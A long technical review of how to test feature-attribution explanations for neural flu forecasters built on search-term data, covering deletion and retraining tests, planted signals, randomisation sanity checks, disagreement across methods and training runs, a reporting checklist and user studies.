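Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that when accuracy falls after a removal, we can't tell whether it fell because the model lost information or because the altered input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained network the cause is clear, because the removal changed the prediction. They object instead that outputs for unfamiliar inputs depend on the network's design and random starting weights, whereas people expect an importance score to reflect what the network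 learned from data. On this view, the table correctly describes each network, but the differences between its rows arise by chance in training.

Analysts can instead use realistic replacement values. If they change the count for B from 50 to last year's 60 instead of to zero, all three networks forecast 3.39 sales. But a term with the same count as last year then can't appear important, however much the network relies on it. The replacement can also change which method performs best, as Zhao and colleagues found with TempShap, so trying several is worthwhile. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) runs a deletion test with three replacement rules and includes a reversed ranking as a control.

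Small removals avoid much of the problem. Deleting ten searches for A lowers the forecast by 1.41 in all three networks, and deleting ten for B raises it by 0.61. The mix stays within the observed range until a third of the searches for B are deleted. But small removals can't show how the forecast would change if a whole topic disappeared from the log.

A third response is to train the model on altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues trained language models on additional copies of texts with most of the words missing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and the models were much less affected by missing words. This training helped more than choosing carefully among five ways of removing words. However, the method can only test explanations of the newly trained model, not of one already in use.

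Training with missing inputs may also change what the model relies on. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that such training approximates conditional replacement, because the model learns to infer the missing inputs from the remaining ones. A flu model trained this way on an unfiltered vocabulary could learn to estimate flu from searches about basketball when the flu terms are absent.

### Removing inputs and retraining

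Hooker and colleagues retrain the model after removing inputs, a procedure they call ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat this for several shares, with five training runs for each. The better the ranking, the faster the new networks' accuracy should fall as the share grows.

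Retraining separates the effect of losing information from the effect of making the images look unfamiliar. On the image collection ImageNet, their network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, since the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

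Removing inputs without retraining the model can mislead, as Hooker and colleagues showed with a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 inputs contained any information about the answer. When they removed the 12 useless inputs first, accuracy without retraining fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began to remove the useful inputs.

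But *GANMEX* (2020) points out that deletion tests without retraining measure one particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose again that a model uses only "nba injury report", and that searches for it rise and fall with those for "flu symptoms". A faithful explanation names the basketball term. If we remove that term and retrain, the new model can use "flu symptoms" and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count the faithful explanation as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original and that redundant inputs can hide each other's importance.

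*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an attribution can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. In the paper's example, the answer is the result of one coin toss, and a second toss is irrelevant. Some models rely on the first toss and others on the second. An explanation that names the first toss for every model gets a better ROAR score than one that correctly names the toss each model uses.

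They also found the problem in practice. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, yet one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes the removed pixels form larger patches, which leaves fewer nearby pixels from which to infer the missing ones. Even without any attribution, removing half of each bird photograph reduced accuracy to 28% if the pixels formed a random rectangle, but only to 71% if they were scattered. A ranking of search terms could similarly score better by placing all the spellings of a phrase next to each other.

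This may partly explain a surprising result from Hooker and colleagues. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random order on all three of their image datasets, while two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies did much better. They observed that the better methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

### Training with and without search data

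Many forecasting studies use a simpler version of the same idea by comparing models trained with and without an input. In *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data*, Dang, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for the Chinese province of Hubei. They combined weekly rates of influenza-like illness from 2020 to 2023 with data on weather, travel and searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. They selected nine of 53 candidate keywords and merged them into one index, giving more weight to keywords that correlated more strongly with influenza cases.

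All the models used past ILI rates. The table shows how much R² changed when the researchers added the search index to the other inputs.

| Other inputs | Transformer | CNN-LSTM | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.48 |
| Travel | −0.32 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.51 |
| Weather and travel | +0.05 | −0.18 | +0.10 | +0.61 |

The first three models are neural networks, and a random forest averages many decision trees. The search index lowered R² in 5 of these 12 comparisons, although Dang and colleagues conclude that it consistently improved R² in all the models. Its effect depended on both the type of model and the other inputs. The random forest showed large gains from the index, but a separately tuned random forest that used only past ILI rates had an R² of 0.76, better than any version with outside data.

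The test covers only 26 weeks, and some of the figures conflict. Adding an index of COVID-19 restrictions reduced the LSTM's root-mean-squared error from 0.45 to 0.28 but also lowered its R² from 0.84 to 0.71. These changes can't both be correct if the two measures were calculated for the same weeks on the same scale.

Even if the figures were perfect, this design could only compare the search index as a whole with inputs such as weather or travel. It could not rank "fever" against "cough", because the models receive a single merged index in which each keyword is weighted by a correlation calculated before training. A list of the most important keywords would therefore describe those correlations, not anything the networks learned. The researchers would have to rebuild the index without a keyword and retrain the models to find out whether it improves the forecasts. They could check whether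 an existing model relies on the keyword by lowering its count slightly, rebuilding the index and rerunning the model.

### A deletion test for a search-term forecaster

Mulc and Steele could run a deletion test on CoSMo without retraining it. Their network receives a search embedding, so the test has to remove searches from the log and recompute the embedding, rather than set some of its 512 numbers to zero. Removing clusters of similar terms together would make sense, because a single misspelling has almost no effect on a national forecast and other spellings can replace it.

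For a cluster *C*, let *V*_C be its number of searches in a week and γ_C its part of the count-weighted sum of embeddings. After removing a share *q* of the cluster's searches, the new volume, embedding sum and forecast (before multipliers) are

*V*′ = *V* − *q* · *V*_C

γ′ = γ − *q* · γ_C

*ŷ*′ = *V*′ · *P*(γ′ / ‖γ′‖)

The analyst needs to go through the search log only once, to calculate *V*_C and γ_C for every cluster and week. The test could then proceed as follows:

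1. Group the terms into a few hundred clusters by their embeddings, before looking at any attributions.
2. For each week outside the training data, add up the attributions of the terms in each cluster and rank the clusters by the size of the total per search.
3. Remove searches in steps of 0.5% of the week's total, starting with the top-ranked cluster, and recompute the forecast after each step. Use the same number of searches in every step so that large clusters have no advantage.
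4. Stop at 5%, or sooner if the new embedding lies further from the training embeddings than ordinary weeks do.
5. Repeat the test with the clusters in random order, in order of search volume, and in order of how strongly their share of searches correlated with the target in the training data.
6. Compare the curves week by week and report how often the attribution order wins. Calculate the uncertainty over whole seasons, because neighbouring weeks are too similar to count as independent tests.

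The percentages are starting points, and the analyst should fix them before seeing any results.

The order by correlation is probably the hardest to beat. It is also close to how earlier models chose their terms. Mulc and Steele note that one flu model began by keeping only terms whose correlation with the target was above 0.5. Comparing the attribution with the order by volume tests whether it does more than pick out popular searches. If the model also uses data from previous weeks, the attribution should also be compared with an order by recency.

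CoSMo's forecast falls when total volume falls, so removing even irrelevant searches lowers it. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with *V* in place of *V*′ to isolate the effect of the mix. In the even week of the two-term example, removing ten searches for A lowers the forecast by 1.41, or by 1.12 if the volume is held at 100.

The direction and size of each change are worth checking, as well as the order. If a term's score is the number of sales per search, removing ten searches should lower the forecast by ten times the score. The table compares this prediction with the actual change in the even week.

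| | Remove 10 searches for A | Remove 10 searches for B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in all three networks | −1.41 | +0.61 |
| Predicted from scores, straight on | −1.2 | 0 |
| Predicted from scores, flat | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Predicted from scores, turning back | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Predicted from gradients | −1.41 | +0.61 |

The turning-back network's scores incorrectly rank B above A and incorrectly imply that removing B lowers the forecast. The straight-on network's scores are much closer to correct. The test can therefore detect misleading scores using only weeks within the observed range.

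Gradients predict the changes almost perfectly, but this is almost guaranteed when the removals are so small. For gradients, the test mainly shows how large a removal can be before the predictions become inaccurate. Planted signals provide a more independent check because the analyst knows their importance in advance.

A tie between the attribution order and the order by correlation would be harder to interpret. The attribution may still be faithful, because the network may rely on the clusters that correlate best with flu, but an analyst could have produced an equally good list without running the network.

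## Testing an attribution with planted signals, random networks and retraining

In a deletion test, the analyst has to infer the right answer from how the forecast changes when inputs are removed. The analyst can instead build data with a known answer and check whether the attribution matches it. Another test is to replace the trained network with a random one, or with one trained on the wrong targets, and see whether the explanation changes. Training the same network many times shows how much the explanation depends on chance.

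### Data with a known answer

To plant a signal, an analyst generates data in which only certain inputs carry information about the target, trains a network, and checks whether the attribution ranks those inputs first. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) used this test on networks that sort time series into two classes. Each series had 150 steps of random noise plus one pattern, such as a sine wave or a shift in level, at a random position. In four datasets the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it lasted 60 steps instead of 30. The researchers trained two types of network on 1,000 series per dataset and explained the predictions for 300 new series with gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the effect.

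Each attribution received two scores. The location score measures how well the top-ranked steps match the planted pattern, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The removal score comes from replacing steps with zeros or noise. It measures how much faster the network's confidence falls when the top-ranked steps are replaced first than when the bottom-ranked steps are.

The two scores often conflicted. Location scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while removal scores were higher for class 0 in six. For sine waves of different strengths, one network's occlusion attributions had a location score of 0.31 for the weak waves and 0.68 for the strong ones. When zeros were the replacement values, the removal scores were 0.56 and 0.23, the opposite order. The average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

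Neither score is clearly the right one. Both classes contain the pattern, so a series without it belongs to neither class, and the training data don't determine how the network responds to such a series. The location score assumes that the network uses the whole pattern, but Baer and colleagues point out that a network might use only the points where the level changes.

The data preparation allows another shortcut. The series were standardised before training, apparently each one separately, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After standardisation, the steps outside a level shift of 2 average about −0.57 if the shift lasts 60 steps and −0.31 if it lasts 30. A network could therefore distinguish the classes largely from steps outside the pattern, and a faithful attribution would then get a poor location score. This may be one reason the location scores for the long level shifts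 were close to random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reduced this problem by using the same images for two tasks. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both were 99% accurate, which would hardly be possible without using the intended object. Two gradient methods highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. A method that highlights whatever stands out would have produced the same map for both.

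### Planting an invented search term

The simplest planted signal for a flu model is an invented search term whose weekly count follows the flu rate. However, the network may not need it. In the two-term example, add a term Q with 6 searches in week 1 and 2 in week 2, which are exactly the sales in those weeks. Many linear models now fit both weeks, including these three:

| | Rate of A | Rate of B | Rate of Q |
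|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores Q | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Uses all three | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.5 |
| Uses only Q | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attribution of zero to Q is correct for the first model, even though Q predicts sales perfectly. In a real search log, thousands of winter terms could likewise make the invented term unnecessary.

A better design gives the invented term Q information that no real term has. The analyst generates a random weekly series *z* with no seasonal pattern, makes Q's count follow it, and adds a known multiple of *z* to the flu rate before training. A decoy term D follows a different random series that has no effect on the flu rate. The analyst can then train a second network on the same searches, but with D's series added to the flu rate instead of Q's, as Yona and Greenfeld did with shapes and digits. A faithful method should rank Q well above D for the first network and the reverse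 for the second.

In CoSMo, the invented term also needs an embedding and enough searches to make a difference. If its embedding is at right angles to the search embedding, adding *n* searches turns γ by about *n*/‖γ‖ radians. The turn should be about as large as the ordinary differences between weeks, or the network may never learn the signal. An embedding close to those of real terms would make the test more realistic but harder to score, because a correct attribution would give those terms some of the credit.

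Before judging the attribution, the analyst has to raise and lower Q's count in weeks outside the training data to check what the network learned. If the forecast doesn't change, a low attribution for Q is correct. If the forecast changes with Q but not with D, an attribution that ranks D as high as Q, or gives Q the wrong sign, has failed.

Passing a planted-signal test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a strong, isolated signal is much easier to find than the contribution of "fever", whose seasonal pattern many other terms share. The analyst can repeat the test with weaker signals, and with signals that partly follow the seasons, to find out where the attribution stops working.

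### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that don't require knowing the correct attribution. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. The other trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. In both cases, an explanation that depends on what the network learned should change.

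The tests covered methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradients substantially, as it should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its pictures look convincing, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained network.

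For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and new signed attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the last layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found correlations near zero at that point. But the absolute values of the attributions still outlined the original object, because multiplying random gradients by the same image leaves much of the image visible.

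Search counts can produce the same effect. Suppose the natural logarithms of the counts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, so that a term one standard deviation above the average is about seven times as common. Let two unrelated networks assign each term a random effect per search, drawn from a normal distribution around zero. The signed attributions, count times effect, are then uncorrelated. But the logarithm of an effect's absolute size has a variance of π²/8, or about 1.23, so the logarithms of the two networks' absolute attributions have a correlation of

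4 / (4 + 1.23) ≈ 0.76

Popular terms rank high in both lists although the networks have nothing in common.

An untrained CoSMo would produce an even more sensible list. With small starting weights, *P* is close to 0.5 for any mix of searches, so count times gradient is close to half of each term's count. In a vocabulary already filtered for colds and flu, this ranking puts the most popular cold and flu searches at the top. To avoid being misled, the analyst should compare signed effects per search and leave out *P*(γ\*), which is the same for every term.

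### What the randomisation tests can miss

Yona and Greenfeld object that the result depends on the task. In an ordinary picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so explanations of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. Guided backpropagation passed the test on tasks where the correct explanation should differ from an untrained network's.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two more problems with the randomisation test. An attribution of pure noise changes completely every time, so it gets an excellent score. And if only the last layers are random, a faithful attribution should stay partly the same, because an input that the intact early layers ignore can't affect the output. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods when they randomised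 weights but clearly better when they hid parts of the image.

The second problem applies to CoSMo, whose embeddings stay fixed during training. Even an untrained network will usually rank a misspelling near its correct form, so their closeness in the ranking is not evidence that a network learned anything about flu.

The tests can still rule out some methods. If two networks respond differently to the same searches and an attribution method gives both the same explanation, that explanation is wrong for at least one of them. But if the explanations differ, both may still be wrong.

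### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found locations in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the false positives expected from so many tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods return plausible explanations even for random networks. It proposes a statistical test. The analyst chooses a measure of how good the explanation is, computes it for the trained network and for *B* randomised copies, and calculates

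*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries the test on probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's internal values. It compares each trained language model with 100 random copies:

| Property | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
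|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Better in every layer | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Locations of places | Much better | Clearly better by the final layers |

A trained network can therefore pass, but much of what looks like learning is already in the inputs. For locations, the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers.

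None of these experiments involves attributions. The paper suggests measuring an attribution by the correlation between its scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs. That would not work well as a test of faithfulness, because gradients predict the effects of small changes about as well in a random network as in a trained one. Their *p*-value would be far from significant even though they are accurate for both networks.

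Random networks are more useful for testing claims about the content of a list. For example, 70 of a flu model's top 100 terms might be recognisable symptoms or treatments. If untrained networks typically produce 65 such terms, the 70 are little evidence that the model has learned about flu.

The paper also responds to the view that better methods will solve these problems without a statistical framework, arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. Another view is that explanations should be judged by whether they are useful in practice, but the paper argues that an evaluation of usefulness can produce false positives too. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Mulc and Steele's examples of search terms would fit that exemption better if they had been presented as hypotheses.

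### Flu rates shifted by half a year

Random networks are an easy comparison because they can't forecast anything. A network trained to learn the wrong season is a harder comparison. The analyst trains CoSMo on the real searches but shifts the flu rates by 26 weeks, so that January's searches are paired with July's flu rates. This works better than shuffling the weeks because the shifted rates are as smooth and seasonal as the real ones, so the network should be able to fit them about as well.

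In the two-term example, the equivalent is to swap the sales of weeks 1 and 2. For the even week, count times gradient gave contributions of 7.07 for A and −3.07 for B before the swap, and gives −3.07 for A and 7.07 for B after it.

In the flu model, winter searches should likewise raise the original network's forecast and lower the shifted network's. The reversal won't be exact, since flu peaks are short and differ from year to year. But for terms with a clear season, the signed effects per search in the two networks should be strongly negatively correlated. If small changes to the searches confirm that the networks respond in opposite ways, a strong positive correlation would be strong evidence against the attribution. Rankings by absolute size can't show the reversal, because "flu symptoms" can be highly informative for both networks, with opposite signs.

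The same experiment would help settle what Mulc and Steele's term scores measure. If the published terms that contain "flu" also rank near the top in the shifted network, the ranking is weak evidence of which searches go with high flu rates. If they fall to the bottom, the network has learned more than how close a term is to the word "flu".

To test whether a sensible-looking list supports the model, the analyst can show doctors the top terms from both networks without revealing which is which. If the doctors find both lists equally convincing, their approval of the original list isn't evidence for the model. This result is likely when the vocabulary is restricted to colds and flu.

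Other shifts can provide more comparisons for the *p*-value, but their number is limited because the national model has only about 200 weeks of data, shifts of about a year restore the correct season, and a shift of 26 weeks is nearly the same as one of 27.

### When attribution methods disagree

Analysts also run into conflicting explanations without setting up any test. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared most about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs. They mostly ignored differences in the attribution values, because methods use different scales.

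The researchers turned these concerns into measures and compared six methods. For a recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed the same word at the same rank less than 10% of the time among the 11 most important words. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they resolve such conflicts in their work. In 86% of the responses, practitioners described either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no way of deciding.

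Some of this disagreement is expected, because plain gradients measure sensitivity while other methods estimate contributions. On data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many other disagreements to differences in the baseline or in what an absent input means. Disagreement counts against a method only if both methods are meant to measure the same thing.

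Readers cannot tell which method to believe from how its explanation looks. For one forecast that Li and colleagues examined, TimeSHAP produced a fragmented map of importance (roughness 0.474), while semantic flow produced a smooth one (0.010). But semantic flow always orders past steps by age, so its map would look orderly whatever the network did.

### When equally accurate networks disagree

Using the same method on a different network can also change the explanation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a test with recurrent networks trained on data from online courses, using five networks per course that differed only in their random seeds. Importance scores varied widely between the networks, but much less when the explanation method was run five times on the same network. Most of the variation therefore came from the networks, not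 from noise in the method.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP values of models with identical predictions on 24 classification datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The SHAP values agreed much more closely between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models.

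However, "identical predictions" means only that the models chose the same class. One model could give a defendant a 51% risk of reoffending and another 99%, and both would count as predicting "high risk". If two models gave the same output for every input that SHAP uses, including the artificial combinations, their SHAP values would be the same.

*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally accurate time-series models can forecast different paths. On one daily dataset, 88 of 2,080 trained models had validation errors within about 5% of the best. Before comparing explanations, analysts should therefore check how closely the models' forecasts agree for the week they want to explain.

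The explanations could still be faithful despite these results. In the two-term example, A's Shapley value for the even week is 5, 3 or 0, depending on the network, and each value is correct for its own network. But one network's explanation doesn't justify a claim about the world. A value of 5 means that A contributes five sales to that network's forecast. It doesn't support the claim that searches for A account for five actual sales, because A has a different value in an equally accurate network.

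Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a list of the most popular search terms would be the same for every network.

### Comparing rankings across training runs

The 40 training runs behind Mulc and Steele's chart of flu forecasts would provide 780 pairs of rankings to compare. A rank correlation over all two million terms would mostly describe the middle of the list. The overlap between the top 100 terms is more relevant, because people read only the top of the list. Two random rankings would share 0.005 terms in their top 100 on average, so an overlap of ten would be far above chance, even though 90 of the terms in each list would be missing from the other.

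Some of those differences would be harmless, such as one misspelling replacing another. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one input took the place of another with about the same importance, probably because the two were closely correlated. Comparing clusters of terms instead of single terms would avoid counting such swaps as disagreement.

To separate unfaithful attributions from faithful ones that differ, the analyst can remove a small share of the searches in one cluster at a time and record how each network's forecast changes. The attributions from each network should predict its own changes. The analyst then checks how well they predict the changes in the other 39 networks:

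| Predicts its own network's changes? | Predicts the other networks' changes? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful for small changes, and the networks agree |
| Yes | No | Faithful for small changes, but specific to one network |
| No | Yes or no | Not faithful for small changes |

Only the result in the last row is evidence against the attribution itself. The result in the middle row is a reason not to publish one network's list as a finding about flu. Even the result in the first row doesn't establish that the finding is true, because all 40 networks learned from the same few winters.

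If the rankings differ, combining many models may help. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the single best decision tree with rankings from at least 10,000 trees of similar quality. On one dataset, the correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) was −0.22, slightly worse than expected from a random order. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlation to 0.64.

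For a neural forecaster, it would be best to average the forecasts as well. The average of 40 networks' gradients is exactly the gradient of their average forecast, and the same holds for Shapley values if all the networks use the same baseline and replacement rule. The averaged list then explains the forecast that health officials receive. If they receive a single network's forecast instead, the averaged list may describe a computation that this network doesn't perform.

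## What evidence supports calling a search-term forecaster interpretable

Researchers who call a forecaster interpretable may mean that its top search terms look sensible, that the list of terms describes what the network computes, that people can use the list to predict or correct forecasts, or that the list reveals something about behaviour in the world. Each of these meanings needs its own evidence. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found no agreed definition of interpretability and asked researchers to choose one and show that their model meets it.

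| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The list looks sensible | Experts prefer it to lists from untrained or wrong-season networks, without knowing which is which | The researchers' own remark that the terms make sense |
| The list describes the computation | The scores predict how the forecast changes when searches change | The scores add up to the forecast |
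| People can use the list | Users predict or correct forecasts better with it than without it | Users say that they trust the model more |
| The list reveals behaviour | The pattern recurs in new periods and in equally accurate models, and other data on why people search support it | One accurate model gives a term a high score |

A list of sensible-looking search terms is the easiest evidence to obtain. Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from pandemics*, grouped 42 flu-related terms by how their search volumes moved during the 2009 pandemic. "Flu prevention", "flu precautions" and "flu safety" fell into three different groups, and only the group with "flu prevention" closely followed the number of cases. Anyone who found one of these terms plausible would probably accept the other two.

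A description of a network's design can also be mistaken for evidence of how the network computes its forecasts. *Influenza Epidemic Trend Surveillance and Prediction Based on Search Engine Data* presents a flu model with three attention modules that "extract the important information among the different features". This phrase describes the modules' purpose, but a test would be needed to show that the information they select drives the forecast.

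Lipton doubts that even linear models are interpretable by nature. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every input and weight has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with a dozen search terms can be both. Nobody could work through one with ten million terms, even though each term's contribution is exact. Intuitive weights can also change depending on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

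### Hypotheses that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers have relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that a test could refute. They take a vague statement about single neurons and strengthen it step by step. The same can be done for a flu forecaster:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Problem |
|---|---|---|
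| Very weak | Symptoms are the foundation of the forecast. | "Foundation" has no testable meaning. |
| Weak | If the network has learned about flu, symptoms will appear among its top 100 terms. | In a vocabulary about colds and flu, they may appear there anyway. |
| Average | If the network relies on searches for symptoms, removing some of them will lower the forecast in winter. | Removing any searches may lower it by reducing the total volume. |
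| Strong | At constant volume, removing 1% of a week's searches, all of them for symptoms, will lower the forecast by the amount the attributions predict, and by more than removing as many searches for medicines. | It can fail on direction, on size or against the alternative. |

Mulc and Steele's fifteen example terms support at most the weak version of the claim that the forecaster is interpretable. Leavitt and Morcos advise readers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and this is good advice for reading a map of neatly labelled clusters.

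*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to explanations that developers use to find faults in a model. Such an explanation needs a stable unit to change, predictable effects of changing it, and clear criteria for success or failure. For search terms, that unit could be a cluster of similar terms, as in CoSMo's deletion test.

### A reporting checklist for search terms

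*Local Additive Feature Attribution* sorts attribution methods by five mathematical choices. For Shapley values, the main choice is the replacement rule, and for integrated gradients it is the baseline and the path. Methods such as LIME depend on how the analyst perturbs the input. A further family, which passes credit backwards through the layers, depends on a conservation rule for dividing it at each step. The survey argues that no method avoids such choices, and it proposes ten items that every study should report. Applied to search terms, they are:

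| Item | What a search-term study would report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The training data, and whether the attributed number is the ILI rate, its log-odds or a rate before multiplication by search volume |
| 2. Features | Whether a feature is an exact term, a cluster or a category, and whether the scores have signs and are per search or in total |
| 3. Baseline | No searches, an average week or the same week last year |
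| 4. Meaning of absence | A count of zero, or independent or conditional replacement |
| 5. Path or sampling | The number of steps between the two weeks' counts, or how many orders of the terms the analyst sampled |
| 6. Properties | Whether the method has completeness and other guarantees |
| 7. Approximation | The sampling error, random seeds and variance |
| 8. Sanity checks | What happens to the list with random weights or shuffled flu rates |
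| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, such as a deletion test and the effect of small changes in the counts |
| 10. Known failure modes | Terms that rise together every winter, and mixes of searches unlike any observed week |

CoSMo's term scores do not satisfy item 3 because each score is the network's output for a single term, not a difference from a baseline. The scores are therefore not additive attributions.

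The checklist is useful but incomplete. The seeds in item 7 are for the attribution method, and no item requires retraining the network, so a list of search terms from a single training run could satisfy all ten. A study of search terms should also report how much the list changes across retrained networks and how the researchers chose the vocabulary.

A reported number can also mean little without a comparison. One of the survey's two worked examples, a credit-risk model, has an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the output changes that the attributions predict and the actual changes. The example doesn't show whether 0.012 is better than a simple alternative would achieve, and it omits the stability measure called for in item 9.

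### What people can do with an explanation

The checklist doesn't require a test with users. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes tests with experts on a real task, tests with people on a simplified task, and tests without people that use a numerical proxy. Deletion tests belong to the last group.

One simplified task is forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead uses "counterfactual simulation" to mean predicting the output after a given change. For a flu model, people might predict the estimate if searches for "cough" doubled.

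Recent results suggest that a correct explanation is not always enough for people to predict a model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this with artificial explanations that resembled feature attributions over time. The researchers shifted the highlighted period away from the one that mattered by different amounts and asked people to predict the model's output. A moderate shift lowered accuracy, but larger shifts made little further difference. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well. The study was online, so the researchers could not fully check participants' effort, and real attributions are noisier than the artificial ones.

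How useful an explanation is also depends on how people reason with it. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants who checked attributes against thresholds predicted the model's output correctly about 75% of the time on a mushroom dataset, while those who reasoned from feature attributions were right about 49% of the time. On a wine-quality dataset, participants who reasoned from attributions were right about 75% of the time. A list of search terms could therefore help with one forecaster and be nearly useless with another.

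Leavitt and Morcos describe two earlier studies of image models. In one, highlighting the important parts of the image or question did not help people predict the model's answers. In the other, it helped only slightly.

Health agencies mostly need to notice when a forecast is wrong, which is a different task from predicting what the forecaster will output. A trial could show epidemiologists past weeks, including some in which the forecast was far too high, and ask them for a better estimate. One group would see only the forecast, a second would also see each cluster's contribution, and a third would instead see contributions from a network trained on flu rates shifted by half a year. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit from seeing contributions would not come from an accurate account of the forecaster. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing with explanations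 written by people, so a fourth group could receive a colleague's short note explaining the forecast.

### When search data do not improve the forecast

An attribution can give search terms a large share of the credit even if the forecaster would be just as accurate without them. In *Towards the Use of Neural Networks for Influenza Prediction*, Aiken, Nguyen and Santillana (2019) forecast flu rates one, two, four and eight weeks ahead in 37 US states and 159 cities. They compared a small gated recurrent unit (GRU) with two linear models, a random forest and a rule that repeats the latest rate. They trained each model on past rates, with and without Google Trends data, and retrained it every week.

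Without search data, the GRU had the lowest errors at four and eight weeks. Adding search data improved the simpler models but not the GRU at any horizon, and the GRU then had the lowest errors only at eight weeks.

The comparison was unequal, however, because the simpler models could draw on 256 search terms per location, while the GRU received ten in total, which the researchers chose for their correlation with flu rates. Aiken and colleagues suggest that search data added too many parameters for the amount of training data. That seems doubtful for the GRU, because the state version already received 1,924 inputs (52 weeks of rates from 37 states). The ten terms may have contained too little new information, and the researchers lacked the computing power to tune the network.

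Aiken and colleagues also examined the linear models' weights, the random forests' importance scores and the GRU's gradient-based saliency maps. In the city-level linear models and forests, past flu rates and searches from nearby cities tended to rank high. These models relied on the last four weeks for short-range forecasts and on the previous season for long-range ones. The GRU's maps highlighted older data for forecasts eight weeks ahead than for those one week ahead. These patterns are plausible, but they report no test of the maps, which they call "only rough approximations of model attention".

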